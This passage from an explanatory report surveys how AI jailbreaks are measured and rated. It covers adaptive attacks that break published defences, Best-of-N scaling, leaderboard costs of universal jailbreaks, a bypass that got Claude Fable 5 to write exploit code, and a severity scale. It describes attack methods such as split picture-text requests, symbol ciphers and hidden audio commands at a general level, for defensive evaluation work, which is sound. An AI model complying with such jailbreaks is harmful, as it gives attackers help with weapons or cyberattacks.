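Layers are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attackers. The probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute. They chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights did almost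 as well.

### Pictures, sound and video

A filter for a multimodal model has to evaluate the parts of a message together. If an attacker splits a request between a picture and a sentence that are each harmless alone, separate filters for pictures and text will both let it through. An exchange classifier that received both could solve this, but it would also have to interpret them in combination. If it is much weaker than the model it protects, an attacker can look for a puzzle that the model solves and the classifier does not. This makes it hard to build such filters to run on little compute.

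A probe avoids part of this problem, because it uses the activations of the model that solves the puzzle. A probe trained on text might not recognise the same danger in a picture. Azulay and colleagues found that the dangerous concept remained detectable inside a small Qwen model, which suggests that a probe could recognise it if its training included such pictures.

If the system shrinks pictures, the filter also has to check the smaller copy, where hidden words may appear.

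For speech, a developer can transcribe the recording and run an ordinary text filter on the transcript. This should catch a plainly spoken request, but a transcript does not reliably show who is speaking. The transcription software may also miss a distorted command that the main model follows. A video filter has to process the frames together with the soundtrack and the user's question, which takes more computation than checking single frames. Anthropic's paid attackers tried putting text in pictures, but neither of the company's two classifier studies gives separate success rates for pictures, sound or video in its main results.

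Checking the output avoids many of these difficulties, because a harmful answer is usually ordinary text, whatever the form of the request. Azulay and colleagues tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier with 0.6 billion weights. Among answers to harmful requests made with their picture-symbol cipher, it flagged most of those that complied and few of the refusals. This is encouraging for such a small model, which doesn't need to process images.

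However, Azulay and colleagues ran this test on only one of their four picture attacks, and the attackers did not try to disguise the answers. An answer counted as caught if the classifier labelled it either unsafe or controversial, but a real product could not block everything controversial. The low false-alarm rate was measured on refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless, so it does not show how often the classifier would block ordinary answers. Some of the misses may not be real, since the researchers attribute them partly to errors by their own judges.

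A text classifier does not help when the harmful output is a picture. The developer then needs a filter that inspects the finished image and compares it with the request, since some pictures are harmful only in context. When Yu and colleagues tested OpenAI's image-generation safeguards with divided requests, the safeguards seldom stopped prohibited content in the finished picture, although they detected the same requests in plain form.

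### Accounts, later review and verified access

Classifiers have to decide within moments, usually from a single conversation, while a later review can look for patterns across many conversations and lead to an account being suspended. Participants in Anthropic's reward programmes could keep trying after the classifiers had blocked them, so the programmes did not test this layer. The one serious jailbreak of the final 2026 system took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 queries at the programme's average pace. On a real account, a long series of blocked queries about weapons would stand out.

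A single block is weak evidence against a user when most blocks are mistakes, as in the example with 10 million requests. Reviewers therefore have to look for repeated attempts, such as the same forbidden question disguised in different ways. Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts over many accounts. Anthropic says that companies copying a model's abilities by training on its answers often use thousands of fake accounts.

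Reviewing conversations later also requires someone to store them, but many businesses want AI companies to store nothing. Anthropic's proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the data on cloud systems that the customer controls. Automated checks scan it for misuse, and by default the customer's staff carry out any human review. This protects privacy, but it works less well if the people responsible for the review are the ones misusing the model. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026. Until then, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention, which left reviewers little to examine later.

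Verified access deals with the false positives that no threshold can remove, because a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to make a weapon can send the same request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards but keeps the other safeguards in place. It complements the company's programme for security workers. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants, but only a set of US organisations could use the model, so most biologists still had to use the weaker Opus models.

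## Measuring robustness before release

Training, filters and account checks each lower the chance that an attack succeeds, and a developer deciding on a release needs to know by how much. The simplest test runs a list of known jailbreaks and counts the successes. It takes few resources, is repeatable, and shows whether an old weakness has returned. OpenAI tests Astra this way with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. However, the result usually underestimates how often new attackers will succeed.

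### Why lists of old attacks flatter a model

Developers can read the same papers and forums as attackers, and they often block published jailbreaks or train their models on them. When a published jailbreak fails, an attacker can change it or try something else, but a test that uses a fixed list of jailbreaks doesn't include those new attempts.

A list of attacks may also have gaps. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, points out that many testers collect attacks informally. Two organisations may therefore test quite different attacks, and neither can easily justify its coverage to an auditor. MLCommons proposes sorting attacks by how they work and covering every category. This would make results easier to compare, but the attacks still wouldn't adapt to the model being tested.

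Two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, show how much the choice of attacks matters. The cloud company Ubicloud gave the model 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks from a published benchmark. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation. The model refused every direct harmful request, but their three jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

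The three jailbreaks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Someone had already published the quickest one for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked every time without changes. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the gap is approximate. But a developer who relied on the benchmark would have missed a jailbreak that was already circulating on social media.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

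An adaptive test uses an attacker who studies the defence and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks repeat a loop:

1. Propose several inputs.
2. Try them on the defended model and score how close each one comes to the goal.
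3. Select the most promising.
4. Use the results to propose better inputs.

They ran this loop with four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, a method that remains unreliable for text. The second was a language model that learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning. The third was a search program that had a language model rewrite the best attempts over many generations. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in an online contest. For each defence, the researchers chose an attacker they expected to do well.

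| Kind of defence | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | 100% |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

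Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The ready-made attacks in a standard test for agents succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

These results show that a low success rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. They do not show that finished products fail nine times in ten, because Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computation and tested each defence separately. They also let the search program see how confident each filter was, which a real product would probably hide. The defences based on training had learned from attacks their developers prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues expect better results from training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red in this way.

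An adaptive test can prove that a defence is broken but not that it is sound, because a better attacker might succeed where the tester failed. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the people in the contest together succeeded in all of them. Automated attackers have improved since then, as GPT-Red's results against human red-teamers show, but a developer still has reason to test with both automated and human attackers.

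Adaptive attackers can also fool an AI model that grades the answers. An attacker who optimises for high grades may find answers that score well without being harmful, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

The result of any such test depends on the attack budget. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a crude method that sent random variations of a harmful request until one produced a harmful answer. It varied the spelling and capitalization of typed requests, the lettering and background in pictures of written requests, and features such as speed and pitch in spoken requests. The method isn't adaptive, because it doesn't use refusals to choose the next variation.

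They used 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every answer that an AI judge had flagged. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one variation worked.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Pictures, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | does not accept audio |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

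An experiment on two models, both now long out of date, shows how misleading it can be to test each question only once. When Hughes and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question once, without variations, it gave harmful answers to 0.6% of them. When they tried 100 variations of each question, it gave harmful answers to 41%. On GPT-4o, 100 variations cost $9 and drew harmful answers to half of the questions.

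Images were the hardest channel to attack on all three models, while the easiest was text for GPT-4o and speech for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer therefore can't test one channel and assume the others are at least as robust.

Hughes and colleagues found that success grew with the number of attempts roughly as a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests for which the attack works, N is the number of attempts per request, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and channel. The two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, give a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28 with natural logarithms. On this curve, the attack would work for about 62% of requests after 1,000 attempts and 88% after 100,000.

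This growth is much slower than the formula for independent attempts predicts. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would rise to over 99% after 1,000. As in the past-tense experiment, some requests are much harder than others.

The curve lets a developer estimate how often an attack would succeed with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate after 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. But they consistently underestimated the rate for the models that turned out to be weakest, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

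Predictions for much larger attack budgets are less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that the data do not follow a clean power law, and derives another curve by changing the assumption about how requests vary in difficulty. Another 2026 study reported that attack success rises faster at very large budgets, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited number of requests in the test sets. Two curves that fit the same 10,000 attempts can differ widely at a million, so a developer who expects attackers to make a million attempts has to test closer to that number.

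Making many attempts is also a poor substitute for adapting an attack to the defence. Best-of-N broke a model protected by Circuit Breakers on 52% of HarmBench requests after 10,000 attempts, while the attacker that Nasr and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate against the same defence.

When OpenAI tested Astra against adaptive attackers allowed n attempts per request, it counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all n. This measure is stricter than an average over attempts, and it can distinguish between models with the same average. Suppose model A gives unsafe help in 1% of attempts on every request, while model B always gives it on 1% of requests and never on the rest. Both have an average attack success rate of 1%. With 100 independent attempts per request, model A succeeds on only 37% of requests and model B on 99%.

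The score still depends on how good the attackers are, since even a large n means little if every attempt is weak.

### What a test without successes can show

Sometimes every attack in a test fails. The success rate in the test is then zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail 5% of the time:

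(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, where the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. After 300 attempts without a success, the upper limit is about 1%. In an earlier example, the success rate had to be one in ten thousand to limit an attacker with 100 attempts to a 1% chance of success. To support that rate, a developer would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

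The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and representative of what the model will face. Three hundred rewordings of one trick are closer to one independent attempt than to 300. The second assumption fails when an attacker adapts, searching for the rare attack that works and then reusing it. A model might fail on only one in a million randomly chosen attacks and still fail every time against someone who has found one that works. The rule therefore limits the estimated risk from attacks like those in the test, but is little help in estimating the risk from an attacker who adapts.

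### What a universal jailbreak costs

In July 2026, FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares leading models and measures their robustness as the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that attackers can combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500.

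They tested them on 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Three stages kept the cost down:

1. Every combination faced eight requests in each domain.
2. Those that worked on at least half of a domain's requests faced 24 new ones.
3. Those that again worked on at least half faced all 72 requests in the domain.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in at least one domain. The whole test used several hundred thousand prompts.

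| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimate above $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is too large to be chance. If anything, the setup favoured the weaker pair, Grok and Gemini, which ran at their highest reasoning level throughout, while Fable 5 and Sol ran at medium in the opening stage. Longer reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak. Across the ten combinations of domain and weak model, the success rates of random search and the expert had a rank correlation of 0.93, so a developer can use an inexpensive random search to find which domains need expert attention.

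The dollar figures are more useful for ranking models than for estimating what an attack would really cost. They cover the fees for using the models and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also depend on how cost is defined. The $58 figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably, correcting for near-duplicates. This gave $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. For cyberattacks on Grok, the announced figure is $24, while this calculation gives $206.

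The announcement also says that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked across every domain. The technical report contradicts this, because a jailbreak needed to work in only one domain to count, and no combination was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

The figure of $14,000 is a statistical limit, because nobody found a universal jailbreak whose cost could be measured. Timm and colleagues used the rule of three, calculating the cost as if the tested combinations had included about three universal jailbreaks, the most that a result of zero allows at 95% confidence. They report the same limit, $14,200, wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including for biology on Grok 4.5, so it cannot be used to compare Fable 5 with Sol, or either with Grok in biology.

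Finding no universal combination among 1,000 random ones also doesn't rule out that many exist. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations could be universal, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. The expert's failure is stronger evidence, because on Grok and Gemini the expert's combinations were about 12 and 26 times as likely to be universal as random ones, yet none of the 500 worked on Fable 5 or Sol.

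Errors in the automated checks add some doubt. An answer counted as harmful only if three checks agreed. Compared with human judgements, they wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. At that miss rate, a technique would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the checks missed a third, so even a technique that always worked would score only about 67%. The miss rate must be lower for the best jailbreaks, since ten jailbreaks counted as universal for biology on the older Grok 4.3 under the same checks. Still, a result of zero is less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity, where the checks missed 11%.

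The largest limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them for so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. One example is Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. The institute says it produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A good result is not enough to show that a model is ready for release, though a poor one can show that it isn't.

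### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for several developers, has measured robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the newer one.

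This is a large improvement from a low starting point. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early test by the institute, four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers repeated basic attacks five times. But the institute does not name the two systems in the later comparison, so some of the improvement may reflect differences between developers. By late 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

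Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took the institute's team about five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. In FAR.AI's 2026 results, Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten, but it had about as many or more in the other four domains. A robustness figure for one domain should therefore not stand for the whole model.

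The institute and Davies both attribute the progress mainly to developers' investment in safeguards, because more capable models were not much more robust. In data from a public contest in attacking agents, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. A developer therefore can't expect the next model to resist attacks better just because it is more capable.

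Davies calls expert time a rough metric. It depends on who the experts are and what they already know, and the institute expects novices to take far longer. It also becomes less meaningful as attackers automate the search, because a program can run overnight with almost no human effort. For automated attacks, the amount of computation or number of queries used is a better measure of robustness than expert hours.

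### Testing every input channel

Most of these tests use text. OpenAI tested Astra with disallowed requests that combine text and images, and measured how often it responded safely. Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol only on hateful content, and that difference was not statistically significant. The test shows whether the model recognises a harmful request when part of it is in a picture. An adaptive visual attack is harder to withstand, because the attacker changes the picture after each refusal or computes pixel changes that make the model comply. OpenAI describes adaptive attackers in its test of conversations, but doesn't say whether they use pictures or sound.

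OpenAI tested its image generator GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures and checked whether the complete system generated or blocked them. These tests evaluate pictures as output and provide little evidence about whether a picture can serve as an attack.

Anthropic's computer-control test of Fable 5.1 comes closer to an adaptive visual test, but it covers prompt injection, not users who want harmful help. Google has published less, at least about injection. One technique in FAR.AI's test turned a text request into a picture of the text. The published results conceal the names of the techniques, so they don't show how well this one worked. MLCommons lists tests that combine text and images as future work.

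A release test that covered every channel would need at least the following, for each channel the model accepts:

| Channel | Attacks to include | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typed text | Requests that an attacker revises over many turns | The model alone and the finished product |
| Pictures | Drawn, disguised and divided requests; pixel changes computed on the model's own weights | The same requests as text and with ordinary pictures |
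| Speech and other sound | Spoken requests; commands hidden in background sound | Written transcripts; digital files and sound played into a real microphone |
| Video | Requests spread over frames, soundtrack and text | Single frames from the same video |
| Web pages, files and screens | Planted instructions that an attacker adjusts to the agent's behaviour | Screenshots and extracted text separately |

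For each channel, the developer would report attack success rates at several budgets, the number of independent attempts, and how often the judge was wrong. The test would also need harmless requests in the same formats, because otherwise a model that refuses every picture would get a perfect score.

The number of attempts needed is not the main obstacle to measuring robustness. By the rule of three, if about 300 independent attempts with a given set of attacks all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that the set's success rate is below 1%. Testing every combination of five channels and five dangerous domains would take 7,500 attempts, or 15,000 to test the model both with and without its filters. FAR.AI ran many times that number of prompts.

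Good adaptive attackers for images and sound are harder to obtain. Besides Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues tried many attacks on speech models without success, and concluded that other effective ones are difficult to find. Developers are better placed than outside testers to build these attackers because they have the weights and far more computing power. OpenAI has already trained GPT-Red to make images that attack agents. A separate attacker of this kind, not used to train the model being tested and extended to jailbreaks and sound, would test much of what current evaluations miss.

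## The Fable 5 suspension and how the severity of a jailbreak is judged

No test before release finds every weakness, so developers and governments also have to decide how to respond when someone reports a jailbreak of a released model. In June 2026, one such report led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and Anthropic proposed a method when the model returned.

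### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, applied export controls to both models. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, whether inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company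 suspended both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier against the technique. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

The abilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked help explain the government's national-security concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A bypass of Fable 5 might therefore have given strangers access to those abilities, and in the first days nobody could be sure how much the technique could bypass.

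Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did not deprive foreign attackers of this capability, because they could have used Kimi.

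This comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were harmless. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have produced, because the report covers only the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to obtain. Anthropic also doesn't say how much guidance it gave the weaker models, and a flaw is much easier to find once someone has pointed to the right piece of code. However, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

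Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, thought the report showed no jailbreak. Whether she is right depends on what Fable 5 should have refused. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block exploit development. Code that demonstrates an exploit comes close to that, even if it falls well short of a finished weapon, so a safeguard arguably failed. But if a jailbreak has to yield help that the user could not easily get elsewhere, Amazon's researchers had not found one.

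Anthropic's position lies between these two. It separates universal jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one kind of dangerous behaviour, and from minor ones, which reach only into the safety margin. It classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June as minor.

The rule for vulnerability searches is hard to apply partly because it depends on the result. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can also find, because this mostly helps defenders, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Nobody knows before a search which kind will turn up. The same request about two different programs can produce one harmless answer and one dangerous one. A classifier therefore can't reliably predict from the request whether the answer will be dangerous, which is one reason to block more requests than necessary.

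### The cost of the fix and what remains secret

The new classifier stopped the technique almost completely but also interrupted routine coding more often, by an amount Anthropic did not publish. Anthropic said the technique had only given access to routine defensive work. If so, many programmers faced extra interruptions to block something that wasn't dangerous.

The classifier's benefit may be smaller still, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the user can still get a similar result from the same product. The classifier is more useful if the technique could have been extended to flaws that only Fable 5 can find, which the published evidence does not rule out.

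Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them.
- It will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them.
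- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic describes these as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It doesn't say whether the government made any of them a condition for lifting the controls.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic has described the bypass only in general terms. Withholding the prompts is sensible, but readers can't judge from such a general description how dangerous the vulnerabilities were. Anthropic also does not explain how the government learned of Amazon's report or quote the government's reasons for the order, and it gives CAISI's conclusion without the test results. In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so other developers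 can't check in advance what kind of jailbreak report would lead to another order.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's proposal for judging such reports is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it drafted with Glasswing partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels: none (CJS-0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. Anthropic derives the level from scores on four axes:

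- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other public models. The highest score, 4, goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. One that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
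- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak may need a very skilled prompter and still produce only what a beginner could find in a manual.

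The quality of the answers matters too. If a jailbroken model reports 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick them out, so the capability gain is lower. The gain should also be lower when a disguise makes the model less able, as it did to Claude Opus 4 on science questions in tests by Cunningham and colleagues.

To find the level, Anthropic adds up the four scores. Adding may seem wrong for quantities that multiply, as they do in the formula for expected harm. But Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying:

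log(g × b × e × d) = log g + log b + log e + log d

Here g is the size of the capability gain, b the breadth, e the ease and d the discoverability. If each point on an axis represented a tenfold increase, a jailbreak that scored two points higher than another on capability gain and one point higher on breadth would be 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as serious. The draft doesn't define the points this precisely, so the example only illustrates the design, and the scores aren't exact measurements.

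If the capability gain is zero, the scores are not added and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This is consistent with the formula, where the whole product is zero when g is zero. The scores are still added when another axis is 0, because that means only that the technique is narrow, laborious or hard to obtain.

If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain and would rate CJS-0, the lowest level, even though it led to a worldwide suspension. That may show how much a shared scale was needed. But Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute, and the rule that scoring stops when there is no capability gain is also the company's main argument in that dispute. A government that sees any bypass as a warning about the next one has no obvious reason to accept the rule.

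### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on a very large number of servers. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious.

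Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the answer gives an attacker nothing new. The capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The rating differs from the earlier case only because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, handles time differently from the new scale. Log4Shell still has the base score of 10 it received in 2021, because an unpatched server is as exposed as it was then. The new scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities rather than the flaw itself.

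Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. SSVC is a decision tree that leads to an action, such as repairing the flaw immediately or monitoring it. Security teams adopted these systems partly because a severity score alone is a poor guide to which flaws to repair first. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood into one level, so a very severe but secret technique may be rated the same as a moderate but public one, even though the secret one needs a careful repair before anyone else finds it and the public one needs a quick repair. Developers could make the difference clear by reporting the four scores alongside the level.

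A jailbreak's capability gain can also rise when a stronger model is released. A jailbreak rated CJS-0 on today's model may still work on its successor, where it could unlock abilities that no other tool offers. One of FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, had already circulated for the previous version and worked on V4-Pro unchanged. A developer that rates a jailbreak as harmless should therefore test it again on every new model.

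### Jailbreaks through pictures and sound

The scale has no axis for the channel of an attack, so using a picture does not in itself make a jailbreak more severe. For example, the picture-symbol cipher that Azulay and colleagues tested worked for most of the cybercrime requests on Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku is a small model, and an open-weight Qwen model answered most of the experiment's requests in the same cipher, so the capability gain is probably zero, which would make this jailbreak CJS-0.

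The result would be very different if a picture attack unlocked exploit development on a model like Fable 5. The table compares three kinds of attack in that case, where the capability gain would be high for all three. The entries are rough estimates based on the definitions of the axes.

| Attack | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture-symbol cipher | High, since it can encode almost any request | High, since the attacker only has to assemble symbols and a key | Full score, since the method is public |
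| One computed picture that works for all requests | High | High for anyone who has the file | Low until somebody shares the file |
| A separate computed picture for each request | High for the method, low for each picture | Low, since every request needs new computation | Full score for the method, low for the pictures |

The definitions are ambiguous for computed pictures. Anthropic scores ease of weaponization from the point where the attacker already has the "recipe" for the jailbreak, which could mean either the finished picture or the method for computing it. Using a finished picture takes no skill, while computing one takes a suitable open model, a lot of computation and perhaps many queries to the target. The score depends on which meaning the developer uses, and a leaked picture file can quickly make a difficult attack easy.

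Attacks that use hidden sound fit the scale even less well. The capability gain axis measures help with hacking tasks against tools such as vulnerability scanners, but the inaudible commands that Liu and colleagues tested give the attacker control of someone else's agent. An attack that makes a phone send its owner's location might score low on this axis and still do serious harm. The ease of weaponization axis covers skill with language models, so it has no clear place for practical obstacles, such as needing an ultrasonic loudspeaker within a metre or two of the victim. Indirect prompt injections need their own scale, or at least an axis for the access that the attacker gains.

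The draft also covers only cybersecurity, so an image that got a model to help with a biological weapon would have no CJS level, even though developers' strictest safeguards also protect against such help.

### Techniques that nobody can soon patch

Anthropic treats the sum of the four scores as a minimum, so reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed. They might also raise it if a fix is unlikely soon because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model.

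Some visual jailbreaks are of this last kind. A request split between a picture and a sentence works because the model can combine the two, and a developer can't remove that ability without ruining the product. The developer can train the model or a classifier to recognise particular puzzles, but an attacker can make new ones.

A long repair time can matter more than anything the four axes measure. If attackers use a jailbreak at a constant rate, a repair that takes 90 days instead of one gives them 90 times as many attempts. If each CJS level is five times as serious as the last, a factor of 90 corresponds to log 90 / log 5, or about 2.8 levels. A low-severity jailbreak that stays open for three months can then be about as harmful in total as a critical one repaired within a day. The draft leaves reviewers to judge how much to raise the rating for a long repair time, so two developers could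 rate the same unpatchable jailbreak differently.

When training cannot fix the problem quickly, the developer can block the channel the attack uses, for example by refusing picture uploads in risky conversations, or it can restrict the model to verified users. Both measures inconvenience legitimate users, and a severity rating should help decide whether that is justified.

### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

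In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes it as similar in style to CVSS, with grades for capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These closely match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, so the Forum seems to have kept the draft's main ideas.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's six members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them had already worked on Anthropic's draft. But a proposal by the Forum does not mean that its members have adopted it. The useful test of adoption is whether a company publishes its ratings and uses them to decide how quickly to act.

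The Forum's membership also limits what a Forum standard can achieve. It does not include the developer of Grok 4.5, the model with the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, or the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. Members do have a way to share the findings they rate, and Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February that they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. This helps when a jailbreak of one company's model also works on another's, but an outside researcher who wants to warn several developers still has to contact each one separately.

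### Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

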